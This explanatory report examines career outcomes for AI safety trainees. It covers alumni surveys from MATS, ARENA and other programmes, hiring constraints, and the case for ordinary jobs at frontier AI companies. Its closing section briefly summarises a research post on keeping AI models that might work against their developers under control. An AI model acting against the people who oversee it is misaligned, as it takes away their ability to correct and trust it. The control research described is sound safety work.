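# Where AI safety trainees go when no safety role opens

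## Trainees, safety roles and the other work open to them

AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence. Technical researchers study what goes on inside AI models, test them for dangerous abilities and try to train them to behave well. The rest of the work is policy, from writing standards to advising governments. Researchers usually enter the field through a short training programme, which may be a fellowship, a bootcamp or a mentored research project. These programmes now train more people than the field has posts for. A *trainee* is someone who has completed one of them, and an *unplaced* trainee is one who has since looked for a paid safety job and not found one.

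### The programmes

MATS, a nonprofit based in Berkeley and London, runs a full-time research fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks. Each fellow works on a project with a mentor, often someone at a company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, who gives at least an hour a week. In autumn 2026 MATS pays fellows $5,000 a month and covers housing, meals and travel. Fellows who do well can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts roughly 80% of the fellows who applied got one, so a fellow's job search can begin more than a year after arrival. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (January 2026), Nathan Labenz, a podcast host and MATS donor, called it the largest pipeline of AI safety researchers in the world, with some 446 alumni. According to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a comment from inside the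 organisation, the acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four- to five-week bootcamp in London for about 30 people. It pays no stipend but covers housing, food and travel. Participants program in pairs. They build a small language model, learn to examine its internals, practise reinforcement learning (training a model by reward), write tests of what models can do, and finish with a week-long project. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is remote and part-time, taking 5 to 20 hours a week for three months. Its spring 2026 round offered more than 130 mentored projects, many open to people who had never done research.

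On the policy side, GovAI offers three-month summer and winter fellowships in the UK, a fellowship in Washington, and year-long research scholar posts. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* lets fellows choose their own research project, while its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* is for other kinds of work. The UK government's AI Security Institute was among the partners that supplied applied projects in summer 2026. ERA runs a paid 10-week fellowship in Cambridge, with two governance tracks and one in technical safety, and keeps its top fellows on in funded full-time positions for six months or more. Pivotal, another research fellowship, accepts about 3% of applicants. Its 129 alumni include staff at government institutes and think tanks, doctoral students and a handful of founders. BlueDot Impact runs courses for people at an earlier stage, who are new to the field.

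Much of the money comes from philanthropy. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds MATS, ARENA and BlueDot, among others. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a member of its staff describes the purpose as, roughly, increasing the amount of talent working to prevent global catastrophes.

Trainees often go from one programme to another. ARENA lists places at MATS and Pivotal among its alumni's next steps, and eight of the 26 people who finished its May and June 2026 course had come from safety work or fellowships. Adding up graduates across programmes therefore counts some people twice.

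### Why so few juniors get hired

Graduates appear to outnumber openings, though nobody publishes a count of the jobs available to them. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. The closest substitute for a count of jobs is her analysis of the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026). The postings span the three years to March 2026, which makes about 1,200 a year across all levels of seniority, and only about 520 of those a year called for research skills. John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They said that organisations lack senior researchers with time to train anyone, and so hire people who can already work without much help.

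The numbers are rough because many jobs never reach the board, one posting can cover several hires, and a three-year average understates current openings if hiring has grown. Some fellows are also students who will not need a job for years. Still, only large errors would close a gap of about four to one. Each year's graduates also compete with experienced applicants and with the previous year's graduates who are still looking.

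More funding would not by itself solve the supervision problem. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so even a well-funded organisation may hire slowly. A weak hire takes up scarce supervision time, so employers look for strong evidence that a candidate is good. They give more weight to having worked with the candidate, or to a strong endorsement from a colleague whose judgement they know, than to credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references count for little ("every professor says their students are brilliant"). A fellowship helps because it lets a known researcher watch the candidate for weeks, but some employers told Teichman that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

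AI tools have made things harder for beginners. Employers in the MATS interviews say senior engineers get far more out of coding agents than junior ones do, because seniors notice when generated code is badly designed, while juniors tend to accept it. Most demand is still for people who can quickly run experiments on someone else's research agenda, which is roughly what a good trainee offers. But these employers expect to need fewer juniors for this work within two to five years.

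Some obstacles are specific to certain kinds of employer. A few larger organisations had room to grow, but internal headcount rules prevented it. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general models, need people to turn safety research into production systems, but they fill these jobs largely with their own engineers, who already know the code. In governance, the usual obstacle is that many technically strong candidates do not understand how agencies and legislatures work, and they cannot learn this by reading.

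These findings call for some caution because Teichman describes them as a synthesis of impressions, he held fewer interviews on governance, and MATS has an interest in a diagnosis that calls for better training programmes. A commenter on *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* instead blames the employers, who in this view cannot say what they need, write the wrong job requirements and never ask mature industries how they hire. Zurek has heard that openings for generalists (people who run programmes and organisations) draw hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet expectations, which would fit either explanation. The supervision account is better supported for research jobs, where independent observers could check it against the number of juniors per senior, but the commenter may well be right about generalists.

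Trainees can fail to find AI safety roles even when the field is short of staff. The field lacks research managers, security specialists and heads of operations, but most training programmes train junior researchers.

### What counts as a safety role

A *safety role* is a job whose main purpose is to reduce severe harm from AI, whether through technical work or policy. A *capabilities role* is a job whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful. A *product role* is a job building, selling or supporting AI products, which helps the company without directly advancing its models. Because safety roles are defined by purpose and capabilities roles by effect, one job can be both. This overlap causes problems in three kinds of work.

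Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples or on people's ratings of its answers, can teach a model to follow instructions. This serves safety because a model that does what people ask is easier to control, and it also makes the model much more useful to paying customers. MATS writes that for safety work to reach production at frontier companies, a change that reduces harmful outputs must not degrade other qualities, such as instruction following, coding ability and factual accuracy.

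On that evidence, the job is a capabilities role by default. Fine-tuning makes a model more powerful in every sense relevant to the definition because it lets people use the model's abilities, even if the model already had them. The job becomes a safety role when the task is to make the model keep to limits, such as refusing to help with a weapon, and the employer would consider the work a failure if the model broke them. An engineer may use the same methods in either role. ARENA teaches the best known of these methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to every cohort.

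Securing model weights is easier to classify, and it is a safety role. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and a thief who copies them has the model and can remove its safeguards. Securing them makes no model more powerful, and it guards against the severe harm that a criminal group or hostile state could do with its own copy of a frontier model. A sceptic could still call this ordinary corporate security, because it also protects the company's most valuable property. Not everyone in a security department has a safety role; someone who protects customer accounts from fraud has a product role. This distinction affects many jobs. In Zurek's count, 48.7% of 645 postings at AI companies carried an information-security tag, against 37.1% for research, though the tag does not show how many of those jobs involve guarding weights.

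Another case is someone who runs operations for a safety team inside a frontier AI company. Zurek describes operations as the backend of an organisation, which includes contracts, salaries, recruitment and the systems a growing team needs. Most of these tasks would be the same in a sales team, but here they serve the safety team's purpose. The contribution can be large, since Zurek thinks a good head of operations might allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. It makes sense to call this a safety role if the job would disappear along with the safety team. An accountant in the central finance department who handles the team's invoices along with everyone else's has a product role. Zurek makes a similar distinction when she notes that organisations can hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, but usually need someone who knows the field to manage programmes or talent.

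These verdicts only classify jobs and don't show whether a given safety team does any good. The classification matters because a loose definition of a safety role can make almost any job at an AI company look like a success for the programme that trained the person in it.

### Never hired, declined an offer, lost the job

A survey that records only current employers would not show how a trainee came to have a product role at an AI company. She may have applied for safety roles and received no offers. She may have declined an offer because the job was in Washington and her family lived elsewhere, or because the product role paid much more. Or she may have held a safety role for two years until the grant ran out.

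A trainee is unplaced only if she looked for a safety role and never received an offer. Her product job then reveals very little about her motives, since she had no safety job to choose. A trainee who declined an offer did have a choice, and her reasons matter. Refusing over location is weak evidence of fading interest, and refusing over pay is somewhat stronger evidence. A trainee who lost a safety role should find another sooner than an unplaced trainee finds a first, because she has what employers say they want most, a record of work that a known colleague can vouch for. These differences also affect estimates of what a programme achieved. An unplaced trainee is a sign of too few openings or a poor match, whereas a lost job is a sign of unstable funding, which better training would do little to fix.

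Timing also makes it harder to tell who is unplaced. On the last day of ARENA's June 2026 course, 13 of the 26 finishers were still applying for safety roles or planning to apply. Those planning to apply had not begun to look, so it would be wrong to call them unplaced.

### The paths and the two disputes

An unplaced trainee who stops waiting for a safety role has five broad choices:

- She can take a capabilities or product role at a frontier AI company, for the income, skills and contacts, perhaps with the hope of moving to a safety team later.
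- She can work in AI security, in the evaluation of models or in government, where some of the jobs are safety roles under another name.
- She can stay in research through a doctorate, a grant for independent work or another fellowship.
- She can found an organisation and so create the post that nobody offered her.
- She can leave for a career outside the field, and may support safety work with donations (*earning to give*, if she picked the job for its pay) or return to it later.

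People who have taken these paths defend them differently, but most of their disagreements are about two questions. The first is whether commitment lasts outside a safety job. The argument for spending five years building *career capital* (skills, contacts, credentials and savings) assumes that people will still want to use it for safety afterwards. If *value drift*, a lasting weakening or change of the original motives, is common, the argument is much weaker, especially for jobs with the highest pay and the most absorbing colleagues.

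Safety training may also supply labour for more capable AI. ARENA acknowledges this possibility and selects applicants partly for their likelihood of pursuing safety "rather than general AI development", because the skills it teaches are useful for both. But it selects them before the course, when they hope for a safety job, so the selection is less effective for trainees who later get an offer from a capabilities team and no safety offer. The harm from accepting such an offer depends on *replaceability* (whether the company would otherwise have hired someone just as good) and on whether the trainee's work brings powerful AI sooner, leaving less time to make it safe.

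## What alumni surveys show about where graduates go

About four in five graduates of the most selective fellowships work in AI safety, according to published figures. Two programmes for people at an earlier stage report a little over one in three. Almost all of these figures come from the programmes themselves, and they rarely distinguish graduates who looked for a safety role and failed to find one from those who never looked. They are therefore a better guide to how many trainees stay in the field than to how many could not find a safety role.

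### The MATS surveys

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of four cohorts, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of those 72, 49% had jobs in alignment (the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 56 people (78%).

A smaller follow-up gives a closer view of people who did not get the job they wanted. In spring 2024, 36 fellows stayed on for a four-month extension. They were a selected group. MATS had turned down 14 of the 50 who applied, and it expected the rest to have a mentor's endorsement and to find their own funding. About five months after the extension ended, in December 2024, MATS had answers from 18 of the 36:

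- Six were doing independent research (33%).
- Four were in doctoral programmes (22%).
- Three had no work (17%).
- One was at a technical safety organisation (6%).
- One was building skills in an industry job outside safety (6%).

The remaining three people probably include a co-founder of the new safety organisation Decode Research and someone who took a technical job outside safety at a frontier AI company. With so few replies, each person accounts for almost six percentage points, and one more hire would have doubled the share at technical safety organisations.

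MATS also reports that 61% of the 18 respondents, or 11 people, were working full-time on safety. Apart from the one person at a technical safety organisation, only the three uncategorised people could have had safety jobs, so at least seven of the 11 were presumably independent researchers or doctoral students. The 61% is not a hiring rate, since at most four of the 18 had safety jobs at an organisation.

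The three people without work are the closest any of these datasets comes to a count of unplaced trainees. MATS calls their situation a partial failure of its support for people leaving the program, though it also cites the shortage of safety jobs. Some had few backup plans or struggled to move from supervised research to industry, and others lacked technical skill or research experience.

Most fellows wanted to join a frontier AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do so and succeeded, and several tried and failed. The one fellow who got a technical job at a frontier company was not working on safety, and at least one person who had aimed for such a company was unemployed. Of the 16 fellows who filled in a survey about their plans near the end of the extension, most were already worried about their technical readiness or about job requirements such as three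 to five years of engineering experience.

This finding rests on 16 people at most, because MATS could compare plans with outcomes only where it had both. Five months is also a short time to finish a competitive application, and the data are almost two years old. In autumn 2025, MATS wrote that more than 200 alumni were working at a range of employers, listing Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI first but also including government bodies and nonprofits. It gave no breakdown, so readers can't tell from the list how many alumni had joined frontier companies or what they did there. Some MATS alumni evidently do join these companies, but few seem to have gone there straight from an extension in 2024.

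In the same autumn 2025 notice, an advertisement for the next programme, MATS gave its best-known figure, that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. It added that 10% had co-founded start-ups in the area. In one notice for the summer 2026 programme, MATS again limited the figure to pre-2025 graduates, but in another it applied "about 80%" to alumni in general. The restriction matters because many recent fellows are still on a funded extension, and counting them would treat the programme's own funding as employment.

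MATS does not explain in these notices how it arrived at 80%. If staff looked up every graduate, the figure is more reliable than any survey discussed here. If they extrapolated from the alumni who answered a questionnaire, it has the same weakness as the 2024 result. The earlier figure of 78% is close, but it doesn't resolve this question because it covered alignment work, while the 80% covers the wider category of safety and security.

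MATS ran another alumni survey in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, when it counted more than 450 alumni. It analysed 106 of these replies in a 2026 review of its admissions process and warned that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond. A table of employers in the review places at least half the respondents from every cohort at a frontier company, which would overturn the finding about frontier companies if the table were correct.

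The table is almost certainly wrong. One row covers 18 people whose latest stay at MATS was the extension after the summer 2025 programme. It lists 94% of them at a safety organisation and 100% at a frontier company, although they could barely have started the extension when they answered. The column for safety organisations ranges from 83% to 100%, but the review's own written summary gives 50% to somewhat over 80%. Neither column is usable as evidence until someone checks it against the original answers.

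The respondents' views on what helped them are more believable. They mentioned improved skills most often (32 times), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Connections and references may have helped because employers hire people recommended by colleagues they trust.

### Other fellowships and courses

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former participants in nine programmes, aiming to cover all the fellowships that might lead directly to a job. Of these, 218 came from MATS, 118 from GovAI, 84 from ERA and 67 from Pivotal. The rest came from smaller programmes, including Talos and Tarbell, which focus on placing people in jobs. Clay estimated that about 80% of alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits, and that about 4.5% were at frontier companies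 outside the safety teams.

Clay acknowledges that his figure is rough. He used AI tools to extract the data, then judged by eye whether each person worked in safety, without a formal definition. Several readers were surprised that the share was so high. Clay replied that MATS had found a similar share, but this is weak support because a third of his profiles come from MATS, and MATS has not explained its own number.

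Using LinkedIn has the big advantage that nobody has to reply to a questionnaire, but Clay could find only people who list the fellowship on their profile. His 218 MATS profiles cover roughly half of that programme's alumni. People applying for safety jobs have good reason to list the fellowship, while those who now work at a bank may not bother, so the missing half probably includes more people who have left the field.

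ARENA surveys participants on the last day of each course, too early for most of them to have found anything. These are the results for its last three courses:

| Course | People surveyed | Confirmed full-time safety post | In a hiring process | Applying | Planning to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 (September–October 2025) | 27 | 4 | at least 2 | 15 | 8 |
| 7.0 (January–February 2026) | 29 | none listed | 4 | 14 | 11 |
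| 8.0 (May–June 2026) | 26 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

For the first two courses, the same person can appear in more than one column. Ten of the 82 people had a confirmed post. ARENA notes that all six people with posts in the latest course had secured them before it began. The four in autumn 2025 may include people returning to work they already had, since ARENA describes them as holding offers to pursue "or to continue pursuing" safety work. For early 2026, ARENA reports one hiring process that came about through the course, and there were at least two in each of the other courses. These figures mostly record what people hoped to do next and don't amount to a placement rate. A follow-up a year later would be far more informative.

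The most complete count covers a 2022 alignment course for beginners, a forerunner of BlueDot's current ones, which had 342 participants. Two years later, its organisers searched for each participant online and sent out a survey. They concluded that 123 people, or 36%, were working roughly full-time on AI safety, compared with 18 at the start of the course. The founder of ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps, gives a similar proportion, about 150 of some 400 alumni, but advises readers to discount it, citing a personal stake in the programme. That count has no published method and appears to include people who went on to MATS.

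Less information is available about where SPAR mentees go. In *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13*, Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias (2025) mention full-time job offers that mentees received as a result of their projects, but don't say how many.

Differences in selection and counting both raise the MATS figure relative to that of the 2022 introductory course, so these figures don't show that MATS is twice as good at getting people into the field. The 2022 course admitted about three-quarters of its applicants, while MATS made offers to about one in 18 for summer 2026. The course's organisers also divided by everyone who took part, so a participant they could not trace counted as being outside safety. A survey that divides by the number of replies leaves such people out. The published numbers are not enough to work out how much each difference contributes.

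### What the missing replies could hide

The 72 people who replied to the 2024 MATS survey were 46% of the alumni, so there were about 157 alumni, and about 85 did not reply. The true share in alignment work could be anywhere from 36% (56 out of 157), if none of those 85 was in alignment work, to 90% (141 out of 157), if all of them were.

The distance between the two limits always equals the share of people who did not reply, which here is 54%. A better result among the respondents would have moved both limits up without bringing them any closer together. The same calculation can be done for the other MATS results:

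| Result | Replies | Respondents it applies to | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 survey: alignment job or independent research | 72 of about 157 | 56 | 36% | 90% |
| 2024 survey: alignment job only | 72 of about 157 | 35 | 22% | 76% |
| Extension: full-time on safety | 18 of 36 | 11 | 31% | 81% |
| Extension: no work | 18 of 36 | 3 | 8% | 58% |

The lower limit for the 2025 survey is almost useless because it could be at most 27% of alumni, even if all 123 respondents were in safety roles.

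The extremes are implausible. Fewer than half of the whole group would be in alignment work only if at most 22 of the 85 alumni who didn't reply were doing it. That is 26%, a third of the rate among those who replied, and it would require people who had left the field to be far less likely to answer the survey. If the alumni who didn't reply were half as likely as the respondents to be in alignment work, the overall share would be 57%. So a majority of these four cohorts was probably in alignment work in 2024, if independent research counts, but the respondents' rate of 78% is probably too high for the whole group.

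The argument that these surveys are biased upward rests mostly on common sense. People like to report good news, and those who have left the field may feel that the survey is no longer meant for them. Some effects may push the other way. Many alumni value the MATS Slack workspace for its job leads, so those still looking for work have a reason to stay in touch, and a researcher with a deadline at a safety nonprofit may ignore the survey email. These effects seem weaker, but nobody has measured the effects in either direction.

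MATS could resolve much of this uncertainty with little effort. It knows who its alumni are and could look up those who did not reply, as the organisers of the 2022 alignment course did. It could also pick 20 of the 85 at random and follow up with them until they answer. That would replace a range of 54 points with a margin of error of at most about 10 points either way. Sending the same survey to everyone again would help less, because the same sort of people would probably answer.

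### What counts as a success

The 2024 survey counts 56 people as working in alignment, 21 of them independent researchers. Excluding those 21 lowers the share in alignment work from 78% to 49%. Whether to include them depends on their circumstances, which the category does not record. One independent researcher may have a two-year grant and not want an employer, but another may be living on savings and finishing a paper while she applies for jobs, which would make her unplaced.

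Some evidence from a small group of MATS extension fellows suggests that independent research is often a fallback for people who want a permanent job. Five months after the extension, independent research was the most common outcome, and MATS writes that several fellows were continuing with it while they looked for permanent positions. Almost all of the fellows who had described their plans a few months earlier had wanted to join an existing organisation, as their first or second choice, and most of those considering independent research had worried about its stability.

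Further training is also hard to classify. In Clay's data, 72 people (11%) did another fellowship after the one he was tracking. The share was 7% for MATS and 20% for ERA. Someone on a second fellowship is doing safety work, and most surveys would count her as a success for the first programme, but she may be there because nobody offered her a job. Doctorates are just as ambiguous, since a four-year position can be a first choice or a way to wait for a better job market.

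To report how many of its graduates were unplaced, a programme would have to ask different questions: whether each person had applied for paid safety roles, whether they had received an offer, who was paying them now, and for how much longer. ARENA's surveys come closest because they separate people who are applying from those who only plan to, but they stop on the day most participants begin their job search.

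### The timing of the surveys

A survey on the last day of a course understates how many people will eventually find work. A survey five months later is better but still early, because the slowest applications may be unresolved and some people will have only just started looking.

Early surveys can also overstate the share of graduates who work in AI safety. About a third of the 106 replies that MATS analysed from its 2025 survey came from people whose latest cohort was the summer 2025 programme or its extension, and they had hardly had time to leave. Clay's profiles include current fellows, who would presumably count as working in AI safety until their fellowships ended. In both cases the measured share would be higher than the share a year or two later, after the stipends had run out.

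Most of the MATS notices count only people who graduated before 2025, which deals with part of this problem because at least nine months or so have passed since they finished. The notices still combine people who finished nine months ago with people who finished three years ago. Clay lists the share of alumni still in safety roles after one, two and three years as an open question that his dataset could answer. Those figures would be more useful than any single percentage, particularly if they showed whether people left the field early because they couldn't find a first safety job, or later, after holding one.

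### What graduates would have done anyway

Even a perfect count of graduates in safety work would not show how many of them got there because of the programme, since selective programmes pick people who are already likely to succeed. The six ARENA participants who had jobs arranged in advance are an example. A survey six months later would have found all six in safety roles, and a careless reader would have credited the course.

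The 2022 alignment course shows how large the correction for participants' earlier plans can be. Its organisers recorded what participants were doing and planning when they applied, which most programmes do not report. The number working on safety rose by 105, or about 31% of participants, but 85 of those people had said on their applications that they already wanted to work in the field. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and the organisers think most of them would not be working on safety without the course. So at most 6% of participants were newcomers whom the course drew into safety work. The organisers also believe the course helped the other 85 find good roles sooner. They may be right, but this rests on the participants' own accounts.

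MATS has asked alumni what they think the programme did for them, and it treats the answers as opinions. People are poor judges of this. Someone who got a job through her mentor's reference knows the reference mattered, but she cannot know whether she would have found a job another way three months later.

The usual remedy is a comparison group, and rejected applicants are the obvious choice, but the published results include almost nothing about them. The retrospective on the 2024 extension gives no outcomes for the 14 people MATS rejected. The organisers of the 2022 course did not report on the roughly 100 applicants they turned down, though they could have tracked them with the same online searches.

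Comparing everyone admitted with everyone rejected would exaggerate the benefit, because the admitted applicants were stronger to begin with. MATS could make a better comparison with records it already has. According to MATS, about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, about 600 reached the last stage and about 120 received offers. At that stage each mentor's group ranked its applicants, made offers to those at the top and put others on a waiting list. The last person to receive an offer and the first person on the waiting list should be much alike, so comparing many such pairs two years later would give a fair estimate of what the fellowship had changed. Some people on the waiting list would have joined another programme in the meantime, so the estimate would show how much MATS adds beyond the alternatives, which a funder choosing between programmes needs to know.

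ARENA has a smaller natural experiment. Seventeen people admitted to its two courses in 2026 had passed the same coding test and interviews as the participants but could not attend, for various personal reasons. That is too few for a firm conclusion, but the number will grow with each course. If most of them turned out to be in safety roles anyway, that would suggest ARENA is better at spotting future safety researchers than at producing them.

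## The case for taking an ordinary job at a frontier AI company

Few of the fellowship alumni Christopher Clay traced had taken jobs outside the safety teams at frontier AI companies. People who defend this choice argue that a few years in a capabilities or product role will make a trainee more useful than a few more years of applying for safety roles would. They also think it is good for people who worry about AI to work throughout the companies that build it. Most don't claim that the work itself makes AI safer.

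### How the fallback comes about

A trainee can end up in such a job without having planned it. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) reports that some companies have encouraged applicants for risk-reducing roles to try out for other roles. 80,000 Hours heard this second-hand and gives no names or numbers, so it is hard to tell how common the practice is. It would not be surprising, though, because safety teams have few vacancies and the companies around them are growing fast. Anthropic had roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, more than double the number a few months earlier, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026). A recruiter who has just turned down a good engineer for the safety team has an obvious reason to mention vacancies elsewhere in the company. The engineer must then weigh a likely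 offer against another round of applications to safety organisations, which may also fail.

A job can also change after the employee has started. 80,000 Hours advises staff to watch for changes that would stop a role from having the effect they took it for. But one expert in its *Anonymous advice*, a collection of short answers on whether people worried about AI should take capabilities roles, thinks employees can fairly often shift an ordinary role towards safety projects. The same expert tells applicants to ask specifically about the safety teams, and not to assume that they must choose between a pure capabilities role and nothing.

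### What the job offers

80,000 Hours considers frontier companies among the best places to learn about AI technology and where it is heading. They also employ many of the people who will most influence how AI develops, who are valuable contacts. Employees can learn the newest models' weaknesses by working with them every day, and can see how competition affects the company's decisions. Early in a career, these gains can matter more than the direct effect of the work, because junior employees have little direct effect and more years ahead to use what they learn.

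An unplaced trainee most needs a record of working without much supervision and a recommendation that safety employers trust, and an ordinary job at a frontier company should help with both. Two years of building systems there would be good evidence that she can work independently, and the company's safety researchers can recommend her if she gets to know them. She also has a clear advantage over trainees outside the company for the production safety jobs that frontier companies fill with their own engineers.

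Trainees can get much of the general training elsewhere. 80,000 Hours points to AI companies that build products without pushing the frontier, and to software jobs at large technology firms. Those employers can't offer access to unreleased models, knowledge of a frontier company's systems, or daily contact with its safety staff. The argument is therefore much stronger for a trainee who wants to join that company's safety team than for one who only needs engineering experience.

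Savings are another benefit. In July 2026 Anthropic was advertising for analysts of nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks at $200,000 to $250,000 a year, according to Arab 48's *أنثروبيك" توظّف خبراء لمنع "كلود" من تقديم إرشادات لصنع الأسلحة* (2026). Those are safety roles, so their pay is only a rough guide to what engineers earn elsewhere in the company. But someone who saved $60,000 from such a salary could support herself for a year at the rate of the MATS stipend, though without the free housing. She could spend that year doing independent research, starting an organisation, or looking for a safety role without needing to take the first offer. Savings also make it easier to resign on principle, although high pay gives people a reason to stay.

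Career capital from an ordinary job is worth more the longer a trainee has to use it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, an interview released in May 2026, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd says people should plan over about five or ten years. He thinks a year spent becoming 20% more productive makes up for the lost time in roughly four or five years. If a trainee has *N* useful years left and spends *k* of them in a job that contributes nothing to safety, she breaks even when her later work improves by a fraction *k*/(*N* − *k*). For two years in an ordinary job, that means a 67% improvement if she has five years left, but only 25% if she has ten.

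The formula assumes that she could otherwise have done full-time safety work from the first day, which an unplaced trainee can't do. If she would have spent those two years half on safety projects and half on applications, and then found a safety role anyway, the required improvements halve to about 33% and 12.5%. The argument is therefore stronger for unplaced trainees than for people with a safety offer. It leaves out any harm done by the ordinary job and assumes that she returns to safety work afterwards.

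Todd is more favourable to long preparation for young people than his five-year figure might suggest. In another interview that month, with 80,000 Hours, he said that a student who has just started college can do little if powerful AI arrives in 2029. In his view, someone who has spent ten years working up to an influential government post might help 10 or 100 times more than a new graduate. A young person might therefore do better to bet on powerful AI arriving later, even at the risk of being too late. His example supports building career capital in general, but a trainee would still need a reason to think a product team is a good place to build it.

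### The advice from 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours first published its review of frontier companies in June 2023 and substantially rewrote it in August 2024. It has made some smaller edits since, but most of the text is still from 2024, and its judgements of particular companies are now old. Its overall recommendation is "it's complicated", though its advice on particular jobs is fairly clear. It favours these roles:

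- technical safety research and engineering
- some governance research and advocacy
- designing and carrying out the company's policies for releasing models safely
- information security, such as protecting model weights from theft.

According to the paper, someone in these jobs can reduce risk even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall. A footnote adds that other jobs can also help, such as an operations role that improves coordination between a safety team and the rest of the company.

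80,000 Hours thinks the main effect of the vast majority of other jobs is to help the company succeed and bring powerful AI sooner. These jobs include research and engineering to make models more powerful, as well as product, business, marketing, communications, human resources, sales and most operations work. It recommends avoiding them all unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership and structures enough to "feel awesome" about them being a force for good. Among technical jobs, it thinks building larger models probably speeds up progress most, while fine-tuning and building applications are less likely to speed it up directly.

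This is stricter than the original version from 2023, in which 80,000 Hours wrote that many capabilities roles, especially junior ones, would not be harmful and might be beneficial. It said that career capital was probably the biggest effect of such a job for someone early in her career, and that a beginner would probably have little impact "whether for good or for bad". It warned mainly against jobs in marketing, commercialisation, fundraising and making the training of very large models more efficient. A trainee who took a junior engineering job in 2023 could fairly say she was following the advice at the time, but one who takes the same job now would need to argue that her company is unusually trustworthy or that 80,000 Hours is wrong.

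80,000 Hours also sets conditions for the person taking the job. She should understand the risks from AI very well, question the effects of her own work and be less sensitive than average to money and social pressure. Once in the job, she should keep friends outside the company, stay in touch with people working on safety and be ready to leave. The conditions are reasonable, but most applicants will think they meet them. Being ready to leave is the easiest to check, since a trainee can work out how many months she could live without the salary.

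Todd's interview in *Your Biggest Lever* is more recent, though he was giving his own views and talking mainly about people who want to work on safety. He was suspicious of the conclusion that the most useful job is at a famous, fast-growing and high-paying company, because it is so convenient. He wanted anyone who joins such a company to have a concrete strategy and a reason to pursue it from inside. He also recommended written commitments to friends who are willing to criticise, because standards can slip gradually. But he would not entirely rule out joining a company to help it win if it seemed more careful than its competitors. Todd thought much of the disagreement came from different estimates of how likely catastrophe is, since people who think safety research has no real hope of working see little point in being inside.

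80,000 Hours discloses in the review that it has a connection to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. This doesn't show that the advice is biased, and the 2024 revision made it more cautious about ordinary jobs.

### How eleven experts divided

By mid-2023, 80,000 Hours had asked 22 well-informed people with a range of views for their opinions on taking capabilities roles, and 11 replied. It did not tally the answers, but on a rough count five were open to such roles under certain conditions, four were opposed or sceptical, and two thought it depended on the kind of work. Because 80,000 Hours chose people for their range of views, these numbers don't show how opinion in the field was divided, but the respondents' reasons are still useful.

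Three of the five experts who were open to such jobs thought that one more person would add little to capabilities and could gain much more in skills and influence. One of them limited the argument to junior staff and warned against senior roles such as fundraising, which advance the company a great deal and teach little that is useful for safety. Another compared an extra researcher with the 6,000 or so authors at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021. That comparison understates the effect of joining a frontier company, which has far fewer staff, each of whom probably matters more than the average conference author. The same expert also believed that shortening timelines "today" mattered little compared with being better placed in the critical period. That is harder to believe in 2026, when some of the forecasters Todd respects gave a 10% chance that AI would take over AI research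 within the year.

The four on the other side thought that capabilities work uses up time the world needs for making AI safe. One thought that even good access to the companies and influence on their researchers were far too small to make up for this. Another told people to take jobs only at companies that neither push the frontier nor publish their methods, and not to work at all if their work would contribute to humanity's destruction. A third pointed out that a few top researchers account for a large part of progress, so very talented people have the most reason to stay away. This is a problem for the career-capital argument, because the trainees most likely to get into a frontier company are also the ones whose work there would advance AI most.

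The two remaining experts cared more about the type of work than about the employer. One wanted people to avoid work that makes it more efficient to train large models with broad knowledge of the world, even if it would help their careers, unless it had a clear safety benefit or careful safeguards. The same expert told students not to worry, because most student projects don't end up mattering. Building a billing system at a frontier company is probably more like a student project than like work that speeds up training, although it does help the company earn money.

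### Influence from inside

The best-known argument for working inside an AI company is *Ten people on the inside* (2025) by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. Shlegeris imagines a company in a rush that mentions the risks of AI but does not take seriously the possibility that its models might work against it, though ten of its employees do. These ten have little political capital, so their work must require few resources and not get in anyone else's way, or their colleagues will undo it. In his scenario, they have about 3% of the company's computing power and could gather evidence of danger, introduce basic safeguards and study how to make the models trustworthy. He thinks ten thoughtful people could reduce the danger substantially.

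Several commenters thought this was too optimistic. One, citing experience at Google, wrote that almost nothing useful can be done there without making someone's work harder. They guessed that the ten would get more like 0.3% of the computing power, though that might still be enough for useful research, and doubted that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would achieve much. Someone who replied agreed that some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill. Others said that information spreads poorly inside large companies, so the ten might not even know what they needed to fix.

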